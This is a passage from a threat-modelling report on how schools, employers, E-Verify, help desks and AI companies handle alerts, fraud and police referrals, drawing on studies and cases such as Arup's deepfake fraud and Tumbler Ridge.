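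The school system and Omnilert said that the technology had worked as intended, which is defensible if "the technology" means the camera software and the reviewers. But a threat model has to include everyone who receives the alert, because each of them can call the police. If ten people receive every alert and each independently has a 2% chance of missing the cancellation and raising the alarm, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With two recipients it is about 4%. Extra recipients can make the system safer by catching a real gun that the reviewers wrongly dismissed, but in Baltimore County each one is also another way for a false alert to reach the police.

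One remedy is to send schools only confirmed alerts. A rival system, ZeroEyes, sends the image to a company employee first, and the employee alerts staff and police if the gun looks real, according to KCUR (2025). A principal would then never see a cancelled alert, but if the employee wrongly dismissed a real gun, nobody at the school would have a chance to notice. Baltimore County kept its design and promised annual reminders about the protocol. Administrators worried about an alert are now supposed to contact the district's safety or schools director. That depends on staff remembering their training when they think a pupil has a gun.

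The software itself is also hard to judge. Omnilert blamed the lighting and the way Allen held the bag, but declined to share the picture, according to The Baltimore Banner. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of crisps. His grandfather asked whether the software had flagged Allen because he is Black. The district replied that alerts concern objects and not people, but software designed that way could still have different error rates for people of different races. To find out, someone would have to film people of different races holding the same objects and count the alerts.

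A modeller should give the review of an alert and the delivery of its result separate entries, because at Kenwood the review succeeded but the delivery failed. The model also needs the number of cancelled alerts a year, which the district has not published, to turn a per-alert chance like 18% into an expected number of police visits. It should include the small chance that armed officers shoot someone, as it should for hoax emergency calls.

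### Software that monitors pupils' accounts

Schools use other software to scan what pupils write and store online for signs of violence or self-harm. In Laird and colleagues' survey, 89% of teachers said that their school monitored pupils' online activity. Error rates are scarce because the companies keep them private, but the Associated Press obtained figures for one product, Gaggle, from Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents there in ten months, and school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework (Fortune, 2025).

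About one alert in three was therefore worth somebody's attention, which may be a good result for a tool meant to find children at risk of suicide. A school that ignores the alerts could miss a child in danger. The figure does not show how many at-risk children the software missed, or whether the 400 or so useful alerts led to help. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, but EFF, a digital rights group, points out that the company devised the measure itself.

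Checking alerts also takes staff time. The Lawrence figures come to about six alerts per school day. If each took 15 minutes to check, staff would spend an hour and a half on them every day, mostly on nonissues. Under that pressure, they may start to dismiss alerts quickly, or pass them on to avoid blame. We can't tell from the counts which happened in Lawrence.

The harm a false alert does to a pupil depends on what staff do first. A Lawrence pupil named Morris said that security guards pulled her out of class over a photography portfolio, according to the AI Incident Database. She worked out that the image was a portrait of two girls in tank tops, and found that someone or something had deleted it from her account. Administrators let her go after she explained, but if the software removes a file before anyone has examined it, the pupil loses the best evidence of her innocence. In another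 case, reported in The Morning Sun's *Schools are using AI surveillance to protect students*, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke in an online chat. The software had correctly found alarming words, so its designers might count the alert as a success, but it could not detect that she was joking.

A threat model should therefore split alerts by the first action staff take, because the same software can lead to a quiet word with a counsellor or to an arrest. The Lawrence figure of roughly one in three is a reasonable starting value for the accuracy of an alert, with a wide range around it because it comes from one district, one product and officials' own judgement of what counted as an issue. It may no longer apply even to Lawrence. The district has replaced Gaggle with a cheaper product, according to Kansas Reflector's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*,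 and the superintendent did not answer a question about how the two compare.

### Unequal punishment for the same act

All of these incidents can end with staff deciding how severely to punish a pupil, and staff do not treat all pupils alike. This is hard to prove from suspension rates, because groups with different rates may also have behaved differently. *Disparities and Discrimination in Student Discipline by Race and Family Income* (Barrett, McEachin and colleagues, 2021) gets round the problem by using Louisiana's discipline records to compare punishments in fights between one Black and one white pupil. Because both pupils were in the same fight at the same school, the comparison removes most other differences. Black pupils received slightly longer suspensions, about one extra day for every 20 fights. Poorer pupils also received longer suspensions than the better-off pupils they fought.

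Black pupils in Louisiana were about twice as likely as white pupils to be suspended at all, and a gap of one extra day per 20 fights is too small to account for that. The records also don't reliably show who started a fight. The study is strongest on the last stage, the length of the punishment, and leaves out everything that happens before a pupil reaches the principal's office.

Owens (2022), in *Double Jeopardy*, tested that earlier stage. She showed 1,339 teachers in 295 American schools a video of a white, Black or Latino boy misbehaving in class, with the actors following the same script. Teachers blamed the Black and Latino boys more and were more willing to refer them to the principal. Teachers in schools with many minority pupils also blamed boys of every race more than teachers in mostly white schools did. Because the videos were assigned at random, the boy's race must have caused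 the first difference. But the teachers knew that no real child would suffer, so the gap may be larger or smaller in their own classrooms.

Neither study involved AI, and there is no comparable evidence on how schools punish pupils over deepfakes or detector scores. Still, if a teacher is readier to believe the worst of some pupils, that tendency has more influence on how the teacher judges an ambiguous score than a fight that everybody saw. A threat model should not use one punishment rate for all pupils unless there is evidence that the rate is the same.

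A school probably can't tell from its own records whether it suspends pupils of one race for longer than pupils of another for the same fight. If the difference in suspension length between two pupils in a fight typically varies by about a day, a study needs roughly 3,100 fights between pupils of different races to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of one day per 20 fights. Only a state or a very large district has that many, so a modeller working with one school will have to take the estimate from studies like these.

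## Employers: checking identity, payment requests and complaints

A school usually knows who its pupils are, but an employer has to find out who an applicant is. Later, it has to check whether a request for money really comes from a director, or whether a complaint about an employee is true. Threat models may rely on all three checks. There is far more evidence on checks of applicants' identity, because the US government runs a national system for them and has paid for several evaluations.

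### What E-Verify can detect

E-Verify is a website where American employers check whether a new employee may legally work in the country. The employer types in the person's name, date of birth, Social Security number and citizenship status. The system compares these with Social Security records and, for noncitizens and some naturalised citizens, with immigration records. If the details match, the employer gets an approval within seconds. If they don't, and nobody finds a typing error or another record that explains the mismatch, the system issues a provisional rejection. The employer must then tell the worker in writing, and the worker has eight working days to contact the government and contest it. A worker who does nothing receives a final rejection, and the employer must end the employment.

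The fullest study is *Findings of the E-Verify Program Evaluation* (2009), by the research company Westat for the Department of Homeland Security. It covers 1.7 million cases from April to June 2008. Westat estimated that 54% of the unauthorised workers checked by employers passed, with a plausible range of 37% to 64% because the researchers had to model workers' true status. About 62 of every 1,000 people checked were unauthorised, and 33 of those passed, so unauthorised workers still made up 3.4% of the people who passed.

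The system compares details with records, but can't tell whether they belong to the person presenting them, so someone using a real citizen's name and number will match. When a Social Security or immigration number had appeared nine or more times in four years, the system still approved 91% of the cases. Some of these cases probably involved temporary workers whose agencies checked them repeatedly, but Westat did not find it plausible that so few involved unauthorised workers.

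The 54% is an average over people with invented or mismatched details, whom the system often catches, and people with a real authorised worker's details, whom it rarely catches. A threat model of a well-prepared impostor should use a pass rate close to 100%.

Photographs could close this gap if employers compared them with the worker. In 2007 the government began showing employers the stored photo for two types of immigration document. Westat estimated that this raised the share of unauthorised workers detected from 45.8% to 46.0%. E-Verify has since added passport photos, but most people prove their identity with a driver's licence. DHS OIG's *USCIS Needs to Improve Its Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification Process* (2021) found that the system had no licence photos at the time of the audit. It also found that in 2019 the system approved about 280,000 noncitizens without the photo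 step, and about 613,000 people because of errors in its licence check. USCIS, which runs E-Verify, had no way to monitor whether employers compared the photos. The agency accepted all ten of the audit's recommendations, so some of these faults may have been fixed.

Employers can rely on the software to check identity while the software relies on them to do it. In Westat's survey, 43% of employers who were asked about the photo tool agreed that it reduced their responsibility to compare employees with their documents. Westat's *Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* (2012) reports that, according to government reviewers, some employers submitted documents they strongly believed to be fake so that E-Verify would be responsible for the dismissal. If the details belonged to a real person, the system approved them. The same evaluation found that employers asked for a review only 7%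 of the time when the name on file differed from the name they had typed.

Employers' satisfaction with an identity check is poor evidence that it works. In a 2010 survey of users published by E-Verify, 94% called the system highly accurate and effective, but an employer who hires an impostor sees the same approval as for anyone else and may never learn of the mistake.

### Wrong rejections and broken rules

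E-Verify rarely rejects people authorised to work, but it makes this error far more often with those born abroad. In the 2008 data, it provisionally rejected 2.6% of authorised workers born abroad before confirming them, compared with 0.1% of those born in the US. Naturalisation records were often out of date, and databases cut off long names or held a name from before a marriage. These rates leave out authorised workers who never contested a rejection, so the true rates are somewhat higher.

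A provisional rejection is a nuisance if the worker can correct it, but the worker loses the job if the employer never mentions it. In its 2012 evaluation, Westat estimated that 6% of final rejections went to people who were entitled to work, and that this would have been 1% if employers had told every authorised worker about the rejection and how to contest it. If the same 6% rate applied to the roughly 54,000 final rejections in the 2008 quarter, about 3,200 people should have kept their jobs.

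For the 2009 evaluation, researchers surveyed 2,320 employers online, visited 109 employers, interviewed 424 workers who had received provisional rejections, and read the files. The answers varied greatly depending on whom they asked.

| Rule | Employers' account | Workers' account or files |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the worker about a provisional rejection | 98% always did | 233 of 403 workers said their employer had told them |
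| Give the worker a written notice | 100 of 101 employers visited always did | 63 of those 100 had at least one worker who reported receiving none |
| Do not run the check on job applicants | 5% did so | Of 42 employers who denied it as a general practice, 35 had a worker who reported it |
| Do not penalise a worker who is contesting | 80% took no action against the worker | 59 of 161 workers reported a penalty, such as delayed training or unpaid work |

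Some workers may have forgotten or misunderstood a notice. But many employers refused a visit, and those who agreed probably followed the rules better than the rest. The files support the workers' accounts, as 56 of 108 employers lacked the notices for at least half of the workers whose records the researchers read.

Of the 12 employers who admitted checking applicants, eight seemed unaware that the programme forbids it. Cost probably matters too, since an employer who obeys the rules has to train and pay someone who may have to leave within weeks. The worker, however, bears nearly all the harm of a skipped notice. A modeller should expect staff to skip steps that protect someone else more often than steps that protect the firm.

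These figures are old. In 2011 and 2012, workers still left more than 80% of provisional rejections uncontested, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2019), but that alone doesn't show that employers were hiding the rejections, because an unauthorised worker has little reason to contest one. The department has since changed how workers learn of a rejection. Employers' compliance is still in doubt. Betz and Mizell (2026) report in *Trump admin targets federal contractors with $53B in E-Verify crackdown* that in November 2026 the government flagged 1,579 federal contractors for possible failures to meet E-Verify requirements and set a deadline of 16 December.

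### Remote workers with stolen identities

North Korea places IT workers in foreign companies under false names and takes most of their pay. The worker applies with a stolen identity, and the company posts a laptop to an American address. An accomplice there keeps it running, often beside dozens of others in a "laptop farm", so the worker appears to be logging in from the United States.

In July 2025 a federal court sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran such a farm from her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Prosecutors said the scheme had deceived 309 American businesses, brought in more than $17 million and caused false information to reach the Department of Homeland Security more than 100 times. They did not say how many of those were E-Verify checks, but E-Verify is bad at detecting stolen American identities.

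The prosecutions continued in 2026. In September federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*). The Justice Department also charged 14 people (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). Two Americans among them are accused of helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies, including some in cybersecurity. That averages roughly $43,000 a company, or several months' pay for many IT jobs, so employers generally did not spot these workers in their first week.

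The North Korean IT worker schemes are about eight years old, so they began before generative AI was much use to them, and it is hard to say how much AI has added. When the Treasury sanctioned ten people and one organisation in October 2026, it mentioned AI tools among the technologies the networks used, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity Over North Korean IT Worker* (2026). The Treasury did not separate AI's contribution from that of stolen documents and cryptocurrency.

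KnowBe4, an American company that trains other firms' staff in security, hired a North Korean as a software engineer in 2024 and published an account of its mistake. The company held four video interviews and confirmed that the candidate looked like the photo on the application, which was a stock photograph altered with AI. The background check came back clean because the candidate had used a real person's stolen identity. KnowBe4 noticed only when the new employee's laptop began loading malicious software. None of the hiring checks tested whether the record and the face belonged to the same person.

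AI can also help an impostor keep the job. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used its Claude system to prepare applications, pass technical tests and do the work. Some seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally in English without it. Managers may therefore not see the poor work that would once have made them suspicious.

Nobody can calculate how often hiring checks stop impostors, because there is no reliable count of those rejected or those still employed. For a fully remote job, a modeller should treat documents, a background check and a video interview as weak protection against a stolen identity, unless the employer also ties the identity to a physical person, for example by inspecting the original documents face to face.

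### Requests for money

Once someone works for a firm, other staff act on requests in that person's name. The usual safeguard against false payment requests is a call-back rule, which requires the employee to call the supposed requester on a number from the firm's own records before paying. The source of the number matters most, because a fraudster will answer a number they provided themselves. Many firms also require a second employee to approve large payments.

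The Arup case shows how an employee can check a request and still be deceived. In early 2024 Hong Kong police described a fraud against a company, and Arup, a British engineering firm, later confirmed that it was the victim. A finance employee in Hong Kong received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video meeting with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, all of whom were fake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

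The employee's first suspicion was correct, and a few years earlier, seeing a colleague's face would have been a reasonable way to settle it. But the fraudsters had arranged the meeting, so it couldn't independently confirm the message. People often fail to recognise a good synthetic face or voice, and a room full of apparent colleagues makes it harder to express doubt. The employee did expose the fraud by initiating contact, but too late. Public accounts don't explain what Arup's rules required or whether anyone had to approve the 15 transfers, so it is unclear whether staff broke a call-back rule or the firm lacked one.

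No published study appears to measure how often accounts staff make the calls their employer requires to check payment requests. Surveys record whether firms have such a rule, not whether staff follow it. The closest field evidence comes from other workplaces.

In a 1966 experiment, Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown caller posing as a doctor telephone 22 hospital nurses individually and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules forbade nurses to act on such a call, but 21 of the 22 were on their way to give the drug when an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, ten said they would have refused. Rank and Jacobson repeated the test in 1977 with a drug that nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to obey. Both samples are tiny, and nurses sixty years ago may have deferred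 to doctors more than clerks now defer to directors. Still, the difference between the results suggests that staff check more when they can recognize a problem and have somebody to ask. The demand for secrecy in the Arup message would have discouraged its recipient from asking colleagues.

In 2015, Jan-Willem Bullée and colleagues sent people to the offices of 118 employees at a Dutch university to ask for their office keys. The study involved no authority figure, and 62.5% of the employees who had received no warning beforehand handed over their keys.

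Ordinary work also makes checking seem pointless to staff. Suppose a clerk handles 500 changes of bank details a year, one of them fraudulent, and checks each with a ten-minute call. The clerk will spend about 83 hours on the phone to stop one fraud. If that fraud would cost the firm $50,000, the calls are worth paying for. But the clerk sees 499 calls that find nothing, some irritated suppliers and a queue of late invoices, and skipping a call almost never does any harm. These numbers are invented, but clerks will have a similar incentive to skip calls wherever genuine requests vastly outnumber fraudulent ones.

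### Requests for access

Help desks face the same problem with passwords. When an employee who has lost access calls, the agent must confirm who is calling before resetting anything. But locked-out staff cannot work, and employers often judge agents by how quickly they close calls.

In July 2025 Clorox sued Cognizant, which ran its help desk, over a cyberattack in August 2023. Clorox alleges that the attacker phoned the help desk and asked for passwords, and that agents handed them over and reset security settings without verifying the caller. It put its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow help-desk service, not to manage cybersecurity.

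If Clorox's account is right, the attacker did not need a cloned voice, because nobody asked for proof of identity. A modeller can easily overestimate AI's contribution to such attacks. Voice cloning helps an attacker where help-desk agents rely on recognising a colleague, or where a manager must vouch for the caller by phone. Where agents skip the identity check, the attacker would have succeeded without AI, and the threat model should not count the check as protection against attackers with or without AI.

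The share of calls on which agents skip the check also understates the risk. If agents skip it on one call in 20, independently each time, an attacker who calls up to 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through without a check (1 − 0.95²⁰). An employer could reduce this risk by flagging an account after a failed attempt, so that the next agent knows about it. The threat model should therefore include whether agents can see earlier calls, as well as how often they verify the caller.

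### Complaints against employees

An employer who receives a recording or messages about an employee has to decide what to believe, and the law does not always require it to be right. In Britain, tribunals apply the test from *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), which requires the employer to have genuinely believed that the employee was guilty, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. An employer can pass this test and still have dismissed an innocent person. The standard is lower in most of the United States, where an employer can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason, subject to contracts and discrimination law. A convincing fabrication could therefore lead to a lawful dismissal that an appeal might not reverse.

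There is very little evidence on how employers weigh complaints. Researchers cannot ethically send false accusations about real employees, and firms keep their investigations confidential. Most of what is known comes from companies that run reporting hotlines. NAVEX, one of the largest, has found that employers substantiate complaints from named people more often than anonymous ones. This doesn't show that anonymous complaints are more often false, since investigators may be unable to ask an anonymous person follow-up questions. Employers also have good reason to take tips seriously. In a 2024 study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 43% of the workplace frauds in its sample came to light through a tip.

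The best-documented fabrication is again the Pikesville recording, which a colleague of Eric Eiswert made after Eiswert began investigating him. The same could plausibly happen in other workplaces, because a colleague knows what would be believable and has something to gain, but one case can't show how common it is.

Employers have an advantage over police and schools in that they hold many of the relevant records. If an employee produces a threatening message supposedly sent by a manager through company email, the employer can look for it on its own server, which is better evidence than a printout from either of them. Door records and calendars may show whether a recorded conversation could have taken place. With a screenshot of a private chat, or a recording made at somebody's home, the employer is no better placed than a police officer looking at a complainant's phone. A threat model should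 therefore separate complaints by who controls the original record. How often human resources staff look for that record is unknown.

Fabrication also makes it easier for guilty people to claim that real evidence is fake. An employer that used to treat a recording as decisive may start to discount it, and then has to decide the case on some other basis.

### What employers use when they lose a signal

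An experiment on hiring suggests how that can go wrong. Many American states and cities have adopted "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from including a tick box about criminal convictions on the application form. The laws aim to help people with criminal records, and supporters hoped they would particularly help Black men, who are more likely to have a record.

For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect there in 2015. The jobs were low-paid and needed little experience, mostly in shops and restaurant chains. The researchers sent the applications in pairs, one under a name that suggested a white applicant and the other under a name that suggested a Black applicant. They also randomly varied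 whether the man had a felony conviction, a gap in employment, or a high-school equivalency certificate instead of a diploma.

Records mattered a great deal where employers asked about them. Men with a conviction received a call back 8.2% of the time and men without one 13.4%, according to J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary of the study. At companies that had to remove the question, the gap between white and Black applicants then grew sharply:

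| | White applicants called back | Black applicants called back | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 11.5% | 10.7% | 0.8 points |
| After the law | 14.8% | 10.4% | 4.4 points |

When job application forms no longer included a question about criminal records, white men with records gained a lot, while Black men without records lost because they could no longer show that they had none. Employers seem to have used race to guess who had a record, but their decisions implied a larger racial difference in conviction rates than exists. An equivalency certificate predicts a criminal record much more strongly than race does, but it made no difference to call-backs.

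The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for these laws, published *Racial Profiling in Hiring* in reply to an early version of the study. It argued that the problem is employers' discrimination, which is already illegal and would continue if the laws were abandoned. This is a reasonable objection to repealing the laws, but in making it the group accepts that employers behaved as the experiment found.

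Other economists studied whether people got jobs. Rose (2021) followed people with convictions in Seattle and found that the city's law had little effect on their employment. Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen found that such laws reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, found a similar fall of three to four percentage points for 2004 to 2014, but a rise of two points for 2014 to 2019 and no statistically significant effect over the whole period. They suggest that the laws are hard to enforce. In one survey, 21% of businesses around Minneapolis and St Paul still asked about criminal records on their forms in 2016. Kaestner and Wang's method also tends to understate any effect, because they could only roughly match people to the laws that covered them.

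These results are compatible with the experiment, because a man who gets fewer calls from restaurant chains may find work elsewhere, and because the chains in the experiment had actually removed the question. The experiment is strong evidence about how employers choose whom to call when they lose a piece of information, but weak evidence about total employment.

No comparable experiment exists for fabricated evidence, so the extension to AI is a hypothesis. An investigator who no longer trusts recordings might look for server logs, or might judge by which of two employees seems the type to have done it. Recruiters who read about North Korean impostors might inspect laptops and documents more carefully, or might quietly stop calling applicants with Korean names. Researchers could test for this discrimination with the same design, by sending matched applications for remote jobs to employers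 who have and have not just received a warning about impostors.

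## Reports from AI companies and platforms to the police

AI companies hold records of what people type to chatbots when they assume nobody else will read it. If a user types plans for an attack, the company can close the account and tell the police. Developers have more control over this mitigation than over any other that depends on frontline institutions, because they choose what to look for, whom to report and how to word the report, though the police decide how to respond.

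### From a flagged chat to a knock on the door

A report passes through seven steps. The first three are based on OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), and the other four on how police handle any tip.

1. Detection. Software scans conversations for signs of danger, using classifiers, blocklists and AI models.
2. Review. Trained employees read a flagged conversation in context, including the user's earlier behaviour. They dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case up.
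3. Threshold. Staff assess the most serious cases against set criteria and notify police if they see "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".
4. Receipt. An agency takes in the report and works out who the user is and which force covers the address.
5. Ranking. That force gives the report a priority.
6. Visit or investigation. Officers go to the door, look up gun records or ask for more data.
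7. Outcome. Officers arrest the person, take them to hospital, arrange help or leave.

If each of the seven steps works in 80% of the dangerous cases that reach it, the chain stops about 21% (0.8⁷) of the attacks it could have stopped.

Police can fail to act even on an excellent report. In January 2018, someone close to Nikolas Cruz called the FBI's tip line and described his guns, his desire to kill people and the chance that he would attack a school. Staff never passed the tip to the FBI's Miami office, and less than six weeks later Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida.

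### What the companies say they report

US federal law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it. Reporting planned violence is mostly voluntary, so each company sets its own rule for when to do it.

OpenAI's criteria for referring violence cases to the police are flexible, because a user may not mention a target, a weapon or a date. The company treats suicide differently. ChatGPT points users to crisis lines and, in the most serious cases, urges them to seek emergency help. OpenAI may also notify the parents of a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. In August 2025 the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. But the next month its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would contact the authorities about a user under 18 if the danger was imminent and staff could not reach the parents.

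OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing any of these numbers.

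According to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), Anthropic reported two conversations to police within six weeks without having published a threshold for either. One of the known cases began in Florida on 26 September, when a woman who used Anthropic's chatbot Claude as a diary allegedly wrote that she would attack a sheriff's office. She faces a felony charge. According to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), the arrest report describes an automated flag, a human review and then a call to the police, but Anthropic has not confirmed the case. In South Korea, police visited a man who had threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a chat and found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*. Anthropic and the police would be most likely to take threats against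 either of them seriously, so these cases are a poor guide to what happens when the target is a stranger.

Google's general policy on user data, which is older than its chatbot, allows the company to give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes that doing so could prevent a death or serious injury. The policy leaves staff to judge how likely the harm has to be.

Police who want more than the first report contains have to ask for it. Under OpenAI's (2025) rules for government bodies, the company releases user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.

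### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself.

OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025, more than seven months earlier. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company's software had flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers considered a referral but did not find "credible and imminent planning", so nobody told the police. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that about a dozen employees looked at the account and some wanted to contact Canadian police. Edelson, a law firm, has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI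 has confirmed part of the story.

The reviewers may have applied their rule correctly, since an attack more than seven months away is not imminent in any ordinary sense. But a rule that requires imminence will miss people who are still a long way from acting. Closing the account also meant that the company lost track of her. She opened a second one, and OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return did not link it to her. The company found the second account only after police had released her name. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, a ban helps by delaying an attacker, and here the delay may have been very short.

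OpenAI says it had already loosened its criteria in the months before the letter, with advice from mental health and law enforcement experts, and that it would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. O'Leary did not mention any review of accounts that staff had closed under the old criteria. If the looser criteria were in force before the attack, such a review might have caught this account, and it would have taken far less work than watching all users more closely.

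After the attack, OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the scores at which its software raises a flag. In October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which somebody fixates on violence, and that it might pause the account of a user who keeps returning to the subject. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The attacker had told ChatGPT that she was a minor, so such an alert might have reached her family in June 2025 if they had linked the accounts.

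It is harder to say what the police would have done with a report. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) said after the attack that officers had been to the home several times over concerns about her mental health. About two years earlier, they had taken firearms from the house, then later returned them when the lawful owner asked. Officers who received OpenAI's report might have connected it to the guns and acted, or they might have made another visit like the earlier ones. A modeller would be guessing to assume either that a referral would certainly have prevented the attack or that it would have had no effect.

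Better evidence about the company's decision should be available soon. Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence, and the company fought to keep the chat logs sealed. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). People reading the logs will know that a shooting followed, so any warning sign will look clearer to them than it did to the reviewers. To judge the threshold fairly, they would also need to see the accounts that looked just as alarming in June 2025 but whose owners hurt nobody. OpenAI has not published how many there were. It is also contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the case.

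### Twenty million reports a year

Companies have reported suspected child sexual abuse material to the authorities in bulk for more than two decades. In the United States they send these reports to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit. NCMEC passes them to police in the country where the suspect seems to be. It received 20.5 million reports in 2024, or about 56,000 a day.

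Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, interviewed 66 people at technology companies, NCMEC, police forces and elsewhere to find out what happens to these reports. Officers told the Stanford team that the volume overwhelmed them, but that deciding which reports to investigate first was a worse problem. Two reports may each describe a person who uploaded a single image, yet one investigation goes nowhere while the other uncovers a man who is abusing a child in his home. Officers can't tell from the reports which case is which.

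The team traced this partly to companies leaving basic information about the user or the file out of many reports. A box on the form records whether an employee has looked at the file. If the company leaves it blank, court rulings on unreasonable searches mean that NCMEC's staff may not open the file and police may need a warrant to do so, which can delay a detective by days. One estimate in the study was that 5% to 8% of reports lead to an arrest.

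In Europe, the share of reports that police judge useful varies widely between forces. Irish police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020, according to figures that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained. They confirmed abuse material in 852 and judged 409, about 10% of the total, to be actionable. At least 471 contained nothing illegal, including pictures of children playing on a beach. Germany's federal police judged about half of the 205,728 tips they received in 2024 to be relevant to a crime. The two forces counted different things, so the gap is weak evidence of which one received better reports.

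NCMEC received 67,000 reports related to generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found child sexual abuse images in data it had gathered to train AI systems. Amazon did not say where the images came from, and NCMEC called its reports "inactionable", so police could do almost nothing with most of the 2025 reports. NCMEC said that AI-related reports from other companies did contain information it could pass on.

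Counts also rise when a company searches harder. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of 2025, when it was matching uploads against known images, and 5,005 in the second half, after it added classifiers that can flag images nobody has catalogued. What users uploaded may have changed little despite the eightfold increase. OpenAI's reports rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025, and it had also expanded its capacity to find and review the material.

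In November 2026 OpenAI released a new detection tool and support for child-safety investigators, according to its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The support matters at least as much as the tool, because better detection alone lengthens the queue of reports waiting to be investigated.

A CyberTipline report of an abuse image contains evidence of a crime, because possessing the image is illegal, but describing a violent fantasy to a chatbot is often legal. Officers who receive a chat log may have nothing to charge, no grounds for a search, and no option but to talk to the person. The log can also be incomplete. OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and police arrested him on suspicion of planning to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer,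 who denies that he is guilty, says investigators received his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, investigators cannot tell whether the chatbot was playing along with a story.

### When the police go to check on someone

If there is no crime to investigate, a report will often lead to something like a welfare check, in which officers visit a person to find out whether they are safe or dangerous. The closest precedent for welfare checks prompted by a technology company is Facebook's programme for detecting suicide risk. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, said in 2018 that it had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. Facebook did not track the outcomes, citing privacy, so the number of people the visits helped is unknown.

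Natasha Singer of the New York Times obtained a few police reports on these visits in 2018. In Ohio, a woman told the officer at her door that she was not thinking of killing herself. He did not believe her and said she could go to the hospital voluntarily or in custody. In South Carolina, Facebook helped officers find a man who was streaming his suicide attempt. These few reports can't show which outcome is more common.

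There appears to be no national count of welfare checks in the United States, so nobody can calculate how often they end in force. The Washington Post identified 178 people whom police shot dead between 2019 and 2021 after somebody had called for help on their behalf. The total number of visits must be far larger, but the risk is not evenly spread. Laniyonu and Goff (2021) studied nine American police departments and estimated that people with serious mental illness were 11.6 times as likely as others to experience police force. Company reports are likely to single out people in that group. If a dispatcher tells officers about a planned shooting, they will also arrive expecting a gun. In Taylor's simulator, that expectation more than doubled the share of officers who shot a man holding a phone.

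Detention is a much more common result than a shooting, but it can also harm the person detained. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) studied involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation in Allegheny County, where patients saw whichever doctor was on duty and some doctors were much readier to detain than others. Among patients whom some doctors would have detained and others would have released, detention nearly doubled both the chance of a violent crime charge and the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months. These results apply only to borderline patients, but a company with a low threshold for reporting will send police to many borderline people.

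Crisis lines usually handle calls without the police. Gould and colleagues (2016) studied 491 calls to American crisis centres from people at imminent risk of suicide. Counsellors got the caller to cooperate in keeping safe in 76% of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's agreement in 25%. Unlike a counsellor, who can ask questions and change their mind, an employee who reads a chat log afterwards usually has no way to speak to its author.

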